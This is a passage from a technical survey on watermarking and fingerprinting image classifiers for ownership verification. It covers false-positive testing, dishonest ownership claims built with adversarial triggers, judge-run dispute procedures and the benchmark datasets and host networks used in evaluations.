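In their 2019 work on piracy resistance, Li and colleagues tested ten times as many keys on even fewer models. Their key is a small block of black and white pixels, 6 × 6 for most tasks, whose pattern and position come from the owner's digital signature. The verifier places the block on ordinary images, using pixel values of 2,000 for white and −2,000 for black, where normal values run from 0 to 1. A marked model should still classify these images correctly, but should give one fixed label when the verifier swaps the block's black and white pixels. Watermark accuracy is the lower of the two success rates, and the threshold is 80%.

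Ten unmarked models were trained for each of six tasks: recognising handwritten digits, spoken digits, faces, traffic signs, everyday objects and physical activities. Tests with 1,000 random watermarks produced no false positives on any task.

This makes 10,000 tests per task. If they were independent, the upper 95% confidence limit on the false-positive rate would be 0.03%. But tests on the same model are related, because whatever makes a model respond to one key may also make it respond to others. Suppose one unmarked model in five had a property that made it pass with every key. The true false-positive rate would be 20%, but there would still be an 11% chance that none of the ten models had the property and all 10,000 tests came out negative.

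The number of models tested therefore limits what the experiment can show about other people's models. If none of them gives a false positive, the same calculation as for pass rates gives an upper 95% limit on the share of all such models that would give one. This limit is about 26% for ten models, 10% for 30 and 1% for 299. Pooling all 60 models of Li and colleagues gives a limit of 4.9%, but this applies only to the average over their six tasks.

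The 1,000 keys do provide good evidence about keys in general. If 1% of keys flagged every model, the chance of drawing 1,000 keys and getting none of that 1% would be less than one in 20,000.

The same issue affects the margin of error when there are some false positives. Suppose 150 of 3,000 pairs, from 30 models and 100 keys, reach the threshold, giving an estimated false positive rate of 5%. Treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. But if two models produced 75 false positives each and the other 28 produced none, the standard error calculated from the differences between models is 3.5 points.

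The scheme's two-part test is a better reason to expect few false positives than the number of tests. A network unaffected by the block will pass the first half but fail the second, because it won't switch to the fixed label. A network whose output is dominated by the extreme values may give the fixed label in the second half, but it will probably misclassify the images in the first. To pass by accident, a network would have to be unaffected by the pattern but dominated by its inverse. Li and colleagues added the second half partly because the first alone produced some false positives, possibly because some parts of an image naturally have little influence on the answer.

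They set the threshold slightly below the watermark accuracy of marked models, so the unmarked models served as a separate check. They report that every test on the unmarked models failed, but they don't give the highest score. A highest score of 79% would suggest that another unmarked model might pass, while 15% would be reassuring.

### Choosing difficult unmarked models

The range of models matters as much as their number. Ten networks that differ only in the random seed may all give the same verification result, while a competitor's network with another design behaves differently. Li and colleagues used one training configuration per task for their ten models. Lukas and colleagues had more variety on ImageNet, where they tested the black-box schemes on public networks from the early AlexNet to the more recent DenseNet. But many of these belong to the same few families, including five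 standard ResNets and four VGG networks. They don't describe the 30 CIFAR-10 networks in their appendix on thresholds.

*DeepTracer* varied the training data, the augmentation and the presence of other watermarks. Its triggers are collages, and its threshold is 20%. The table shows watermark accuracy on CIFAR-10 classifiers that do not carry the owner's watermark.

| Training of the suspect model | Ordinary accuracy | Watermark accuracy |
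|---|---|---|
| Similar images from another collection | 82.52% | 0.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.39% | 0.06% |
| CIFAR-10 with MixUp | 84.78% | 0.31% |
| CIFAR-10 with CutMix | 85.11% | 4.50% |
| CIFAR-10 with AugMix | 80.67% | 0.04% |
| Composite watermark | 84.75% | 6.58% |
| MEA-Defender watermark | 84.28% | 5.93% |
| DeepTracer watermark, other source classes and target | 84.16% | 7.64% |
| DeepTracer watermark, same source classes, other target | 84.73% | 3.29% |

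MixUp blends two training images into one, while CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another. Developers use both to improve accuracy, not to add watermarks. The CutMix network responds more to collages than the other unmarked networks do, possibly because it was trained on many images composed of pieces. Its watermark accuracy is 75 times that of a network with standard training, but still far below 20%.

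Models with other watermarks that also combine images from several classes score highest. This case is realistic because a competitor may well mark its own model with a similar scheme. If the evaluation had included only plain CIFAR-10 networks, models without the watermark would have appeared to score below 0.1%. An owner might then have chosen a threshold of 5%, which would have flagged three of the nine configurations.

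*DeepTracer* reports a false-positive rate of 0% for each configuration after repeated training with new seeds, but doesn't give the number of models or report any change of architecture in this experiment. If there were ten models per configuration, the upper limit on each false-positive rate would be 26%. The large gap between 7.64% and 20% is more reassuring than the 0% rate, at least for models like the ones in the table.

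Its main comparison reports a watermark accuracy of exactly 0.00% on unmarked models for all three datasets. This result needs more caution because the key excludes every collage that the unmarked reference network assigns to the target class, so testing the key on that network must give zero. The newly trained networks in the table are a fairer test.

Models trained to resist adversarial examples are difficult cases for adversarial keys. Their developers train them on altered images with the true labels, which is also how the host learns the key of Le Merrer and colleagues. An honest developer's robust classifier could therefore match more of the key, even if the developer has never seen the marked model. Lukas and colleagues give this as a reason thresholds are hard to set, but they don't mention any adversarially trained models in their list of ImageNet networks. Their threshold of 0.716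 may therefore be too low for such models.

Some schemes also process the suspect model before they read the watermark, and unmarked models have to go through the same steps. *HufuNet* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2021) hides most of a small neural network among the host model's weights and keeps the small network's last layer secret. To verify ownership, the owner extracts the hidden weights from the suspect model, adds the secret layer and checks whether the small network still classifies pictures of clothing. If a thief has rearranged the suspect model, the owner first reorders its parts to match the marked model as closely as possible. If parts are missing, the owner fills the gaps with zeros. Lv and colleagues warn that filling them with weights from the marked model could cause false positives, because this would put part of the watermark into the suspect model. Reordering also uses the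 marked model as a guide, but they state that reordering and zero-filling do not lead to false claims against innocent models. An evaluator can check this by applying both steps to unmarked networks.

Similar training data can be the hardest case for methods without a watermark. In the three tests on independent models described earlier, dataset inference wrongly indicated theft every time. If two developers separately collect photographs of the same kinds of object, their classifiers will learn much the same features, and the method can misidentify this similarity as copying. Three models are a small sample, but they are enough to show that false positives are common for such models. If the three cases were independent, the lower 95% limit on the false-positive rate would be 37%.

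Trigger sets with random labels avoid this particular problem, but watermarks that rely on natural features of the images have less protection.

### Wrong key or unmarked model

Evaluators use two kinds of negative control. In the first, they test a marked model with the wrong key. A positive result would mean that the model responds to unusual inputs in general, so strangers could claim it and owners couldn't tell apart copies with different keys. In the second, they test an unmarked model with the right key. A positive result would mean that the owner could accuse an honest developer of copying the model.

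Li and colleagues also ran the first kind of control, testing other people's random keys on marked models. The watermark accuracy of these keys was close to one divided by the number of classes. With the tests on unmarked models, they ran both controls, which matters because a scheme can easily pass one and have trouble with the other.

In *X-Mark*, Kulkarni, Guo and Huang (2026) mark a dataset of chest X-rays so that its owner can recognise models trained on it. A generator network makes small changes to 10% of the X-rays labelled "No Finding" (no disease), and a model trained on the dataset learns to associate the changes with that label. To test a suspect model, the owner applies the changes to 100 X-rays without that label and measures how much the model's probability for "No Finding" rises. A one-sided paired t-test then checks whether the average rise is greater than a margin of 0.25.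 The table also includes SSCL-BW, an earlier method on which X-Mark builds.

| Test | X-Mark, average rise | X-Mark, p-value | SSCL-BW, average rise | SSCL-BW, p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key, marked model | −0.0005 | 1.0 | −0.0004 | 1.0 |
| Right key, unmarked model | 0.2564 | 0.41 | 0.2925 | 0.058 |
| Right key, marked model | 0.8378 | 10⁻⁵³ | 0.8705 | 10⁻⁶⁰ |

With the wrong key, the probability hardly changed. The p-value is 1.0 because the average rise was far below the margin of 0.25. The model was marked, so this control shows only that it did not respond to that other watermark. A p-value of 1.0 does not make it certain that a model is unmarked.

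With the right key, the unmarked model's probability for "No Finding" rose by 0.2564 on average, just above the test's margin of 0.25. The p-value of 0.41 means that if the true average rise were exactly 0.25, an average rise at least this large would occur 41% of the time. It is not the probability of a false positive, and it is not evidence that the watermark has no effect on the unmarked model. The model responded strongly, and the test came out negative only because the rise was so close to the margin. The reported figures imply a standard deviation across images of about 0.28, so a test with a margin of zero would have given a p-value far below one in a billion.

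Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that this result points to a higher risk of false positives. They suggest that the changes resemble features that classifiers learn naturally from X-rays. A more direct explanation is that they train the generator to make changes that cause an unmarked classifier to predict "No Finding". These changes are adversarial examples, which may well work on other unmarked classifiers too.

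X-Mark changes the marked model's answer on 100% of the test images, but some of those images may also have changed an unmarked model's answer. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the high success rate with very few marked training images to this sensitivity. They do not report the success rate for an unmarked model, which would show how much the marking adds.

They also state that X-Mark reduces the probability of false positives by 12%. This figure matches the relative difference between the average rises on unmarked models, 0.2925 and 0.2564, but the average rise in one model is not a probability of false positives.

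The number of images can also decide the outcome. If the average rise and the standard deviation stayed the same, the test of SSCL-BW would wrongly flag the unmarked model with about 110 images instead of 100, and the test of X-Mark would do so with about 5,200. Marked models show a rise of more than 0.8, so a higher margin would solve this problem for both. With a margin of 0.5, for example, neither unmarked model would come close to being flagged, however many images the owner used. The owner would still need to test more unmarked models to see whether any exceed 0.5.

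## Tests with dishonest ownership claims

The experiments on unmarked models used keys drawn the way an honest owner would draw them. Their false-positive rates do not apply to a claimant who deliberately picks triggers that many independent models will misclassify in the same way.

Classifiers trained for the same task share many mistakes. Adversarial examples made for one model often mislead others, a property called transferability. A claimant who uses such images as triggers, with the shared mistakes as labels, has a key that many models match without being copies. Such a key may be so rare among honestly drawn keys that an evaluator finds none in 10,000 tries, but a dishonest claimant needs only one. The binomial test does not protect against such a key either, because it assumes random labels.

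The requirement of non-trivial ownership covers this case. Adi and colleagues try to meet it by sampling their triggers at random, but a judge cannot tell from a finished trigger set whether the claimant did the same. Kallas and Furon (2022) also object in *ROSE* that Adi and colleagues claim their method makes this kind of forgery extremely hard but offer no experiment to support the claim.

### The dispute procedure

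Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, tested dishonest claims under a common procedure with a claimant, a suspect and a judge. Before any dispute, the claimant publishes a timestamped commitment to their identity, their model and their trigger set. The judge later accepts the claim if it passes four checks:

- The claimant's own model matches more of the trigger labels than the decision threshold requires.
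- The suspect model does too.
- The commitment fits the model and triggers that the claimant has revealed.
- The claimant's timestamp is earlier than the suspect's, if the suspect has one.

The judge needs only query access to the suspect model, and the suspect need not know about the test.

The timestamp stops a thief from adding a second watermark to a stolen model and claiming to be its first owner, provided the real owner has already registered the model. It also stops anyone from claiming a registered model with a key built from that model's answers. But it proves only when a key existed, not how the claimant chose it. Someone who prepares a dishonest key early can use it against every model that appears later, and the early timestamp makes the claim look stronger.

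Liu and colleagues assume that the claimant has data similar to the suspect's but no access to the suspect model while preparing the key. This makes the claimant's task hard. Most published schemes do not mention timestamps, and Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a timestamp, so a real claimant could often tailor the key to a particular model.

### Three ways to set the threshold

The judge must set one threshold for all claims before receiving any. To set it, the judge watermarks a model, draws an honest trigger set and measures watermark accuracy on other models. Liu and colleagues consider three rules.

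The first threshold is the highest watermark accuracy among independent models. It is low, so few thieves escape, but even an honest owner can easily accuse someone falsely.

The second method sets the threshold at the lowest watermark accuracy among a set of stolen copies. A false claimant then has to match far more triggers, but a thief can escape detection by damaging the watermark slightly more than the judge did when making the copies. Liu and colleagues made their copies by briefly fine-tuning the marked model on its own answers, which leaves most of the watermark in place, so their thresholds were higher than they would have been if the copying had done more damage.

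The third rule averages the two kinds of model, and Liu and colleagues consider it the most sensible in practice. In their results, it gives a threshold midway between the other two. This midpoint does not correspond to a particular false-positive rate. All three rules rely on honest triggers, so none of them measures how well a dishonest key can do.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The experiment covered four watermarks and two fingerprints. Fingerprints identify a model without altering it. The watermarks were EWE, DAWN, one by Adi and colleagues, and a "blind" watermark by Zheng Li and others, in which an encoder network hides the mark in ordinary-looking images. The blind watermark's designers expected that nobody without the encoder could produce a working trigger set.

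Liu and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into two parts, one for the claimant and one for the suspect, and did the same with ten classes from ImageNet. They tested three combinations: different data and architectures, different data with the same architecture, and the same data with different architectures. Each trigger set had 100 images, altered so slightly that people could still recognise the contents, and each result is an average of five runs. The table gives the thresholds and the suspect's watermark accuracy as percentages.

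| Dataset and scheme | Threshold, independent models | Threshold, average | Threshold, stolen copies | Data and architecture differ | Only data differ | Only architecture differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Adi and colleagues | 10.0 | 29.0 | 48.0 | 94.3 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10, EWE | 1.8 | 32.9 | 64.0 | 69.3 | 100.0 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10, DAWN | 1.0 | 38.5 | 76.0 | 69.3 | 100.0 | 78.3 |
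| CIFAR-10, blind watermark | 23.0 | 61.5 | 100.0 | 94.3 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| ImageNet, Adi and colleagues | 15.0 | 23.5 | 32.0 | 72.6 | 93.7 | 84.6 |
| ImageNet, EWE | 12.0 | 37.5 | 63.0 | 87.6 | 97.0 | 89.0 |
| ImageNet, DAWN | 3.0 | 42.5 | 82.0 | 87.6 | 97.0 | 89.0 |
| ImageNet, blind watermark | 30.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 72.6 | 93.7 | 84.6 |

The false claims scored above the averaged threshold in all 24 cases. According to Liu and colleagues, only the blind watermark resisted false claims at the strictest threshold, but their figures show that DAWN also did in one case, where the false claim scored 69.3%, below the threshold of 76.0%.

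The blind watermark resisted dishonest ownership claims only because its threshold was 100%. Independent models matched the same number of dishonest triggers for it as for the scheme of Adi and colleagues. With a 100% threshold, a thief could also escape detection by changing the stolen model's answer to a single trigger. Even a perfect copy would fail verification, because the procedure requires a score above the threshold.

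The four schemes have only two distinct sets of accuracies between them, so they are not four independent tests. One set comes from triggers for which the claimant could use whatever wrong label the models tended to give, and the other from triggers that needed a prescribed wrong label. Liu and colleagues also report average accuracies instead of the share of claims that succeeded. Some of the five runs may therefore have failed where the average is close to the threshold, as for EWE on CIFAR-10 (an average of 69.3% against a threshold of 64.0%).

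On CIFAR-10, a claimant whose model had only 75.0% ordinary accuracy could still beat every averaged threshold against a suspect model with 86.3%. Preparing a trigger set took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor, not counting the time to train the claimant's models.

One of the two fingerprints, which uses adversarial examples meant to mislead only copies, also failed at every threshold. The other, dataset inference, produces false positives even when the claimant is honest. Independent CIFAR-10 models scored up to 90.0, while stolen copies scored as low as 72.8, so any threshold low enough to catch every stolen copy also flags some independent models.

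### One deployed service

Liu and colleagues also tested Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service, on a task with two classes, male and female. They trained a classifier on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and prepared 100 triggers without knowing Amazon's architecture or training data. With the scheme of Adi and colleagues, Rekognition matched 68.4% of the trigger labels on average. The thresholds were 25.7% from independent models, 59.0% from stolen copies and 42.4% from the average of the two, so the false claim succeeded under all three.

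The Rekognition test is the only one here on a deployed system, and it shows that a false claim can succeed against a model the claimant did not help build. To check that Rekognition was independent, Liu and colleagues ran dataset inference on it with honest data and found no sign that Amazon had trained it on CelebA.

However, a task with two classes is unusually favourable to the claimant. There is only one wrong answer, so any two models that misclassify the same image agree. With ten or 1,000 classes, they would also have to choose the same wrong class to agree. A test of one service on one task can't establish how often false claims would succeed against commercial classifiers in general.

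The result also depends on a lenient threshold. With two classes, a model that guessed at random would match about half of the labels, which is more than the averaged threshold requires. If the judge required random labels and applied the binomial test, a claim would need 66 matches out of 100 at the 0.1% level and 74 at the one-in-a-million level. The average false claim would pass the first test and fail the second. The weakest of the stolen copies would fail both, since it matched only 59%.

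### Taking the choice of triggers away from the claimant

The most direct remedy is for the judge to generate the trigger set. For a watermark like that of Adi and colleagues, the judge would draw random images and labels, and the owner would train the model on them. The labels are then independent of every unmarked model, so the binomial calculation applies even if the owner is dishonest. However, the judge has to generate a trigger set for every owner who wants a watermark, although few will ever have a dispute. For many fingerprints, the judge can wait until a dispute arises because the model does not have to be trained on the triggers. The remedy does not work for DAWN, whose triggers come from customers' queries, or for dataset inference, where the claimant can manipulate the training data beforehand.

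A less demanding option is to let the owner generate the triggers by a fixed procedure that the judge can repeat. The secret seed used by Poursiami and colleagues and the digital signature used by Li and colleagues both allow this. A claimant can then no longer alter individual triggers, but can still try many keys and register the best one. In the running example, about one key in 3,400 reaches 14 matches on a given unmarked model. If unmarked models tend to classify the triggers alike, a key that works on the claimant's own models may also work on other people's.

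Hashing the labels does not always prevent false ownership claims from succeeding. In *DAWN* (2019), a keyed hash determines which queries get a false answer and what that answer is. Liu and colleagues still succeeded in most cases because each trigger's label is separate from the others, so the claimant can work on one trigger at a time.

Kallas and Furon instead compute all the labels from a joint hash of the whole trigger set. Changing a single pixel in one trigger redraws every label, so a claimant cannot fix the mismatches one by one. If the judge requires m matches, the expected number of attempts is 1/P(M ≥ m), where P(M ≥ m) is the binomial probability of reaching m by chance. Kallas and Furon define the rarity of a result as

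R = −log₂ P(M ≥ m),

so a forger needs about 2^R attempts. With 40 triggers on MNIST, their marked model matched 82.5% of the labels, which gives a rarity of about 86 bits and would take a forger nearly 10²⁶ attempts.

However, a forger only has to reach the judge's threshold, not the real owner's score. In the running example, reaching a threshold of 14 matches would take about 3,400 attempts. To make a forger try at least 2⁸⁰ times, the judge would have to require 36 matches out of 50. An intact copy with 47 matches would still pass, but a damaged copy that gives each label with 40% probability almost never would. Protection against dishonest claimants therefore requires either a much higher threshold or a longer key.

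Watermarking with this scheme lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 0.9 points when Kallas and Furon adapted a network already trained on ImageNet. They estimated the forger's work by calculation, treating the hash as random.

Yao and colleagues embed hashed messages in a model's weights, which likewise prevents a claimant from reading a message out of someone else's model and presenting it as their own.

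In some verification methods, the claimant supplies both the triggers and a trained program that reads the watermark. A dishonest claimant can train this program to find a watermark in any model. To prevent this, *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies a fixed rule with no trainable parts to the model's highest class probabilities. The claimant still supplies the trigger images, so the judge would have to control those separately.

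### Checking the triggers that a claimant submits

If owners make their own triggers, the judge can test the triggers on independent models and reject the claim if those models are flagged too. Liu and colleagues propose this check but do not test it. In slides also titled *False Claims Against Model Ownership Resolution*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues add that the judge can spread the cost of the models over many disputes, but needs suitable training data. A claimant might use repeated disputes to learn how the judge's models behave, so disputes would have to be expensive or limited in number. The check also requires timestamps, because a key tailored to one suspect model would pass it.

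Liu and colleagues suggest rejecting a key if its triggers flag all of the judge's models. If the judge has ten models and a dishonest key flags 90% of independent models, this rule rejects the key only 35% of the time, assuming the results are independent. Rejecting any key that flags even one model would almost always catch the dishonest key, and it would reject an honest key with a false-positive rate of 0.029% only about 0.3% of the time. This stricter rule is clearly better for keys with random labels. For stamps or adversarial images, where honest keys can have much higher false-positive rates, it could reject many genuine owners.

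The judge could also demand a cryptographic proof that the claimant followed the prescribed procedure. For watermarks, a dishonest claimant cheats in the initial choice of images, which such a proof does not cover. A proof could work for many fingerprints, whose test images are computed from the model, but it would also have to cover the model's training, which Liu and colleagues think would take far too much computation.

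*Agentic Copyright Watermarking against Adversarial Evidence Forgery with Purification-Agnostic Curriculum Proxy Learning* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes cleaning the submitted images before running them through the suspect model. The cleaning program removes small alterations, and its settings stay secret. In a CIFAR-10 test with 1,000 triggers, cleaning reduced the watermark accuracy of forged triggers from nearly 100% to between 7% and 12%, roughly chance level. But it also reduced the accuracy of genuine triggers from 99% to 59%, or to 83% if the owner had trained the host model to handle such cleaning.

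Even 59% is far above 12%, so a threshold between the two would have separated genuine from forged triggers in this test. The main drawback is that a damaged copy can lose less watermark accuracy before it falls below the threshold. The forgeries came from standard attacks that did not account for the cleaning, and a claimant who prepared for it might do better.

Finally, innocent developers could protect themselves by training their models to resist altered images. When Liu and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, the false claim's watermark accuracy fell from 94.3% to 32.5%, but ordinary accuracy also fell from 86.3% to 83.1%. They say this training takes 3 to 30 times as long as usual. The remaining 32.5% is still above the averaged threshold of 29.0% for Adi and colleagues' scheme, so the false claim could still succeed. It seems unfair to ask developers to accept a worse model because someone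 might make a false claim, especially when the 

protection could fail.

### Fixing the expected answer in advance

*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safeguard against false ownership claims based on fingerprints. Many existing fingerprinting methods compare two models' answers on chosen images and treat similar answers as a sign of copying. A dishonest developer can choose images so easy that every competent model gives the same confident answer. Under the proposed method, the developer instead registers a 256-bit target, such as a small black-and-white logo, and adjusts a set of images until the model's outputs on them spell out the target. The ownership claim succeeds only if the suspect model reproduces the target with a bit error rate below 31.6%.

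FIT-Print recognised all 48 copies in the main experiment and produced no false positives in 144 tests on independent models. Five earlier black-box fingerprints had false-positive rates between 4.0% and 39.6% in the same tests. However, the 144 tests reused copies of only four original models, so they are limited evidence about other people's models.

Shao and colleagues also simulated a dishonest developer who adjusted the images on independent models as well. The bit error rates on independent models hardly changed and stayed above the threshold. This is encouraging, but it is a single attack by the scheme's designers, who acknowledge that they have no formal proof of resistance.

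Shao and colleagues calculate that a false claim succeeds with a probability below one in a billion, but this assumes that each bit from an independent model matches the target with probability one half. A dishonest claimant chooses images to make that assumption false, and it can fail even with honestly chosen images. When the suspect model returned only its top class, one version of FIT-Print had an average bit error rate of 36.9% on independent models, rather than the assumed 50%. If every bit were wrong with that probability, independently of the others, about 3.5% of independent models would fall below the threshold. The calculated guarantee therefore does not apply in that setting, although they observed no false positives there.

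FIT-Print requires a modest amount of computation. Preparing the images took less than 0.6 hours even for the largest image classifier that Shao and colleagues tested, and the model itself does not change. But the method needs a trusted registry for models and fingerprints, which does not yet exist. The researchers suggest that intellectual property offices or AI regulators could run one.

*SWAP* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed target in a watermark for soft prompts, which are small trained additions that adapt the image-and-text model CLIP to a particular task. The paper first shows that images altered to mislead CLIP also misled two independently prompted versions of it, so a conventional trigger set would be open to false claims. Its own watermark makes the model rank several extra class names in a secret order. Five names have 120 possible orders, so an accidental match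 is less likely than with a yes-or-no test. But all these prompts use the same underlying CLIP model, so the prompted models may put some names in the same order even without a watermark. A claimant who chose the names and their order could exploit this, so here too it would be safer for the judge to draw them at random.

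## Datasets and host networks used for comparison

Most evaluations of classifier watermarks use the same few image datasets and network designs. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) embedded 11 trigger-set watermarks in classifiers for each of five datasets, producing 55 marked models. The host networks ranged from LeNet-5, a very small convolutional network from the 1990s, to ResNet-56 and EfficientNetV2-S. The table lists the common datasets, with hosts from published studies.

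| Dataset | Content | Image size in pixels | Classes | Test images | Hosts | A typical study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 10,000 | LeNet-5 and other small convolutional networks | Lee and colleagues |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | Varies, usually rescaled | 43 | 12,630 | ResNet-18, ResNet-56 | *ComMark* |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 32 × 32 | 10 | 10,000 | ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-28-10, ViT-S | Ngo and colleagues |
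| CIFAR-100 | Objects, animals, plants | 32 × 32 | 100 | 10,000 | VGG-16, ResNet-34, ViT-B/16, Swin-V2 | Yao and colleagues |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Reduced ImageNet photographs | 64 × 64 | 200 | 10,000 | ResNet-18, EfficientNetV2-S | Lee and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 224 × 224 after cropping | 1,000 | 50,000 | ResNet-50, DenseNet | Lukas and colleagues |
| VGGFace | Faces | 224 × 224 | 2,622 in the full collection | – | ResNet-34 | *ComMark* |

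ViT and Swin are vision transformers; the other hosts are convolutional networks. Papers often use only part of VGGFace. In *ComMark*, an unmarked network assigned the target label to 0.96% of the face triggers, which suggests a subset of about 100 people.

### How the dataset affects the measurements

The number of classes sets the chance level. With 50 random labels and a significance level of 0.1%, verification needs 14 matches on CIFAR-10 but only three on ImageNet. The number of classes also affects the chance level for some shared-label keys. The compressed triggers in *ComMark* still look like ordinary images, so an unmarked network gives the target label about as often as the target class occurs. The rate is 9.48% on CIFAR-10, 2.32% on GTSRB and 1.03% on CIFAR-100. A 9% threshold would therefore be well above chance on CIFAR-100 but below it on CIFAR-10.

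The size of the test set and the difficulty of the task determine the smallest embedding loss that an evaluator can detect. The accuracies in the next table are for unmarked hosts trained by Lee and colleagues, except for ImageNet, where the host is the ResNet-50 of Lukas and colleagues. If two equally good networks made independent errors, their measured accuracies would differ by no more than the value in the last column 95% of the time.

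| Dataset | Matches needed (of 50) at the 0.1% level | Unmarked accuracy | Chance difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14 | 99.06% | 0.27 |
| GTSRB | 7 | 95.03% | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 14 | 92.97% | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 72.37% | 1.24 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 4 | 77.90% | 1.15 |
| ImageNet | 3 | 75.48% | 0.53 |

CIFAR-100 is therefore good for keeping false positives low but poor for measuring small losses in accuracy. Caltech-101, which Yao and colleagues also use, is even worse for measuring them. It has only about 9,000 images, and with 2,000 of them used for testing, chance could produce a difference of nearly three points.

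Lee and colleagues compared nine of their schemes with the unmarked hosts in the table, on every dataset except ImageNet. Of the 45 differences, 35 are within the chance limits. Three of the other ten are gains, all on GTSRB, and each of those three schemes had a clear loss on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. One of the three, which uses adversarial triggers, gained 2.18 points on GTSRB and lost 1.18 on CIFAR-10. The host was a ResNet-56 in both cases, so the change of sign can't be due to the architecture, but it might be due to variation between training runs.

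Training cost limits how many unmarked models a study can use. Lukas and colleagues put the rent of their graphics processor at 43 cents an hour, so training cost them about 43 cents for a CIFAR-10 network and $43 for an ImageNet network. Showing a false-positive rate of at most 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 unmarked models, which would cost about $1,300 for CIFAR-10 and $129,000 for ImageNet. A large company could afford $129,000 to protect a valuable model, but few university groups could.

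### Spare capacity in the host

A host network with spare capacity can learn a watermark with little loss in its other performance. For watermarks in the weights, the relevant capacity is that of the layer that carries the message. When Lukas and colleagues tested the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, that layer had 9,408 weights in the ImageNet host and 432 in the CIFAR-10 host. These numbers are consistent with the first layer of each network, with 64 filters of 147 weights and 16 filters of 27 weights, respectively.

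The scheme averages the filters before reading the message, so if those were the layers, 147 averaged weights carried the message on ImageNet but only 27 did on CIFAR-10. Each bit requires one weighted sum of these values to have the right sign, and 27 values can usually satisfy only about 54 such random conditions at once. A 100-bit message would then almost never fit completely into the CIFAR-10 host, however long the owner trained it. Most of the bits could still be right, so verification could succeed at a moderate threshold.

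### One scheme on many hosts

Yao and colleagues tested a single scheme, NeuralMark, on an unusually wide range of hosts. The scheme's 256-bit message, the hash of a secret matrix, also determines which weights carry the message. The owner lines up repeated copies of the message with the weights of one layer and selects only the weights that fall next to a 1. After four rounds of selection, about one weight in 16 remains. The owner averages these in groups and trains the host until the averages yield the message.

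The comparison covers nine architectures trained on CIFAR-100, with and without the watermark. Every host network was trained from scratch for 200 passes through the data, with the same learning rates. The table leaves out VGG-13, a shallower version of VGG-16.

| Host | Unmarked accuracy | Marked accuracy | Embedding loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 77.06% | 77.03% | 0.03 |
| VGG-16 | 72.75% | 72.61% | 0.14 |
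| MobileNet-V3-L | 61.11% | 61.80% | −0.69 |
| GoogLeNet | 60.71% | 60.02% | 0.69 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 59.67% | 58.41% | 1.26 |
| Swin-V2-S | 55.88% | 55.87% | 0.01 |
| Swin-V2-B | 52.99% | 53.57% | −0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 39.07% | 39.22% | −0.15 |

The average loss is 0.09 points. Judging by the spread between hosts, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the average is about half a point. Even the 1.26-point loss for Wide ResNet-50 could be due to chance with 10,000 test images at that accuracy.

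Most of these hosts are poor classifiers, though. Wide ResNet-50 scored 17 points below the smaller ResNet-34, and ViT-B/16 classified fewer than 40% of images correctly. Many of the designs were made for much larger images, and vision transformers normally start from a network pretrained on far more data. The experiment shows that NeuralMark fits into many architectures, but it is weaker evidence of how much accuracy a well-trained transformer, the kind an owner would want to protect, would lose.

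Yao and colleagues also marked AlexNet and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-101, Caltech-256 and Tiny-ImageNet. NeuralMark's embedding loss ranged from −0.33 to 0.38 points. Across NeuralMark and three rival schemes that also embed the watermark in the weights, the marked network was more accurate than the unmarked one in 22 of 40 comparisons: 15 of 20 with AlexNet and seven of 20 with ResNet-18. All four schemes are compared with the same unmarked accuracy for each host and dataset, so an unmarked network that scores slightly low by chance can change the result of four comparisons at once.

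Message length made no visible difference to accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 75.84% with 64 bits and 76.27% with 2,048, and it didn't rise or fall steadily in between. The standard set-up, with 256 bits and four rounds of selection, appears in three of the paper's comparisons with accuracies of 76.34%, 76.46% and 76.74%. The 76.74% figure and the CIFAR-10 figure beside it exactly match the results for the rival scheme VoteMark in the main comparison, so they may be a copying error.

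### What 100% detection leaves unmeasured

NeuralMark's "watermark detection rate" was 100% for every host and dataset. This rate measures the share of watermark bits recovered correctly, not the share of networks that passed verification, so all 256 bits were right in each marked network. If each figure comes from one network, the two experiments included 19 marked networks, and all of them passed. The lower 95% confidence limit on the pass rate is then 85% for the 19 networks together, but only 5% for any one combination of host and dataset, because each was tested on a single network.

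A perfect score also can't show which host networks were close to failing. The scheme of Uchida and colleagues, one of the three used for comparison, started at 100% too. After Yao and colleagues fine-tuned its CIFAR-10 networks for CIFAR-100, 97.3% of the watermark bits still matched in ResNet-18 and 92.2% in AlexNet. Reporting how far each weighted sum lies from zero would reveal such differences before any bit flips.

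The detection rates cover only marked networks. This gap is minor for NeuralMark, whose hashed message allows the binomial calculation, but would be serious for a trigger set with a shared label.

Ngo and colleagues found that the host network can affect validity. They tried three training methods on ResNet-18 and the transformer ViT-S, with eight keys for each method and host. On ResNet-18, 23 of the 24 marked networks matched every trigger label and the other matched 99.5%. On ViT-S, only 16 of 24 matched every label. They could not run two other methods, EWE and ROWBACK, on the transformer because the implementations rely on ResNet layers.

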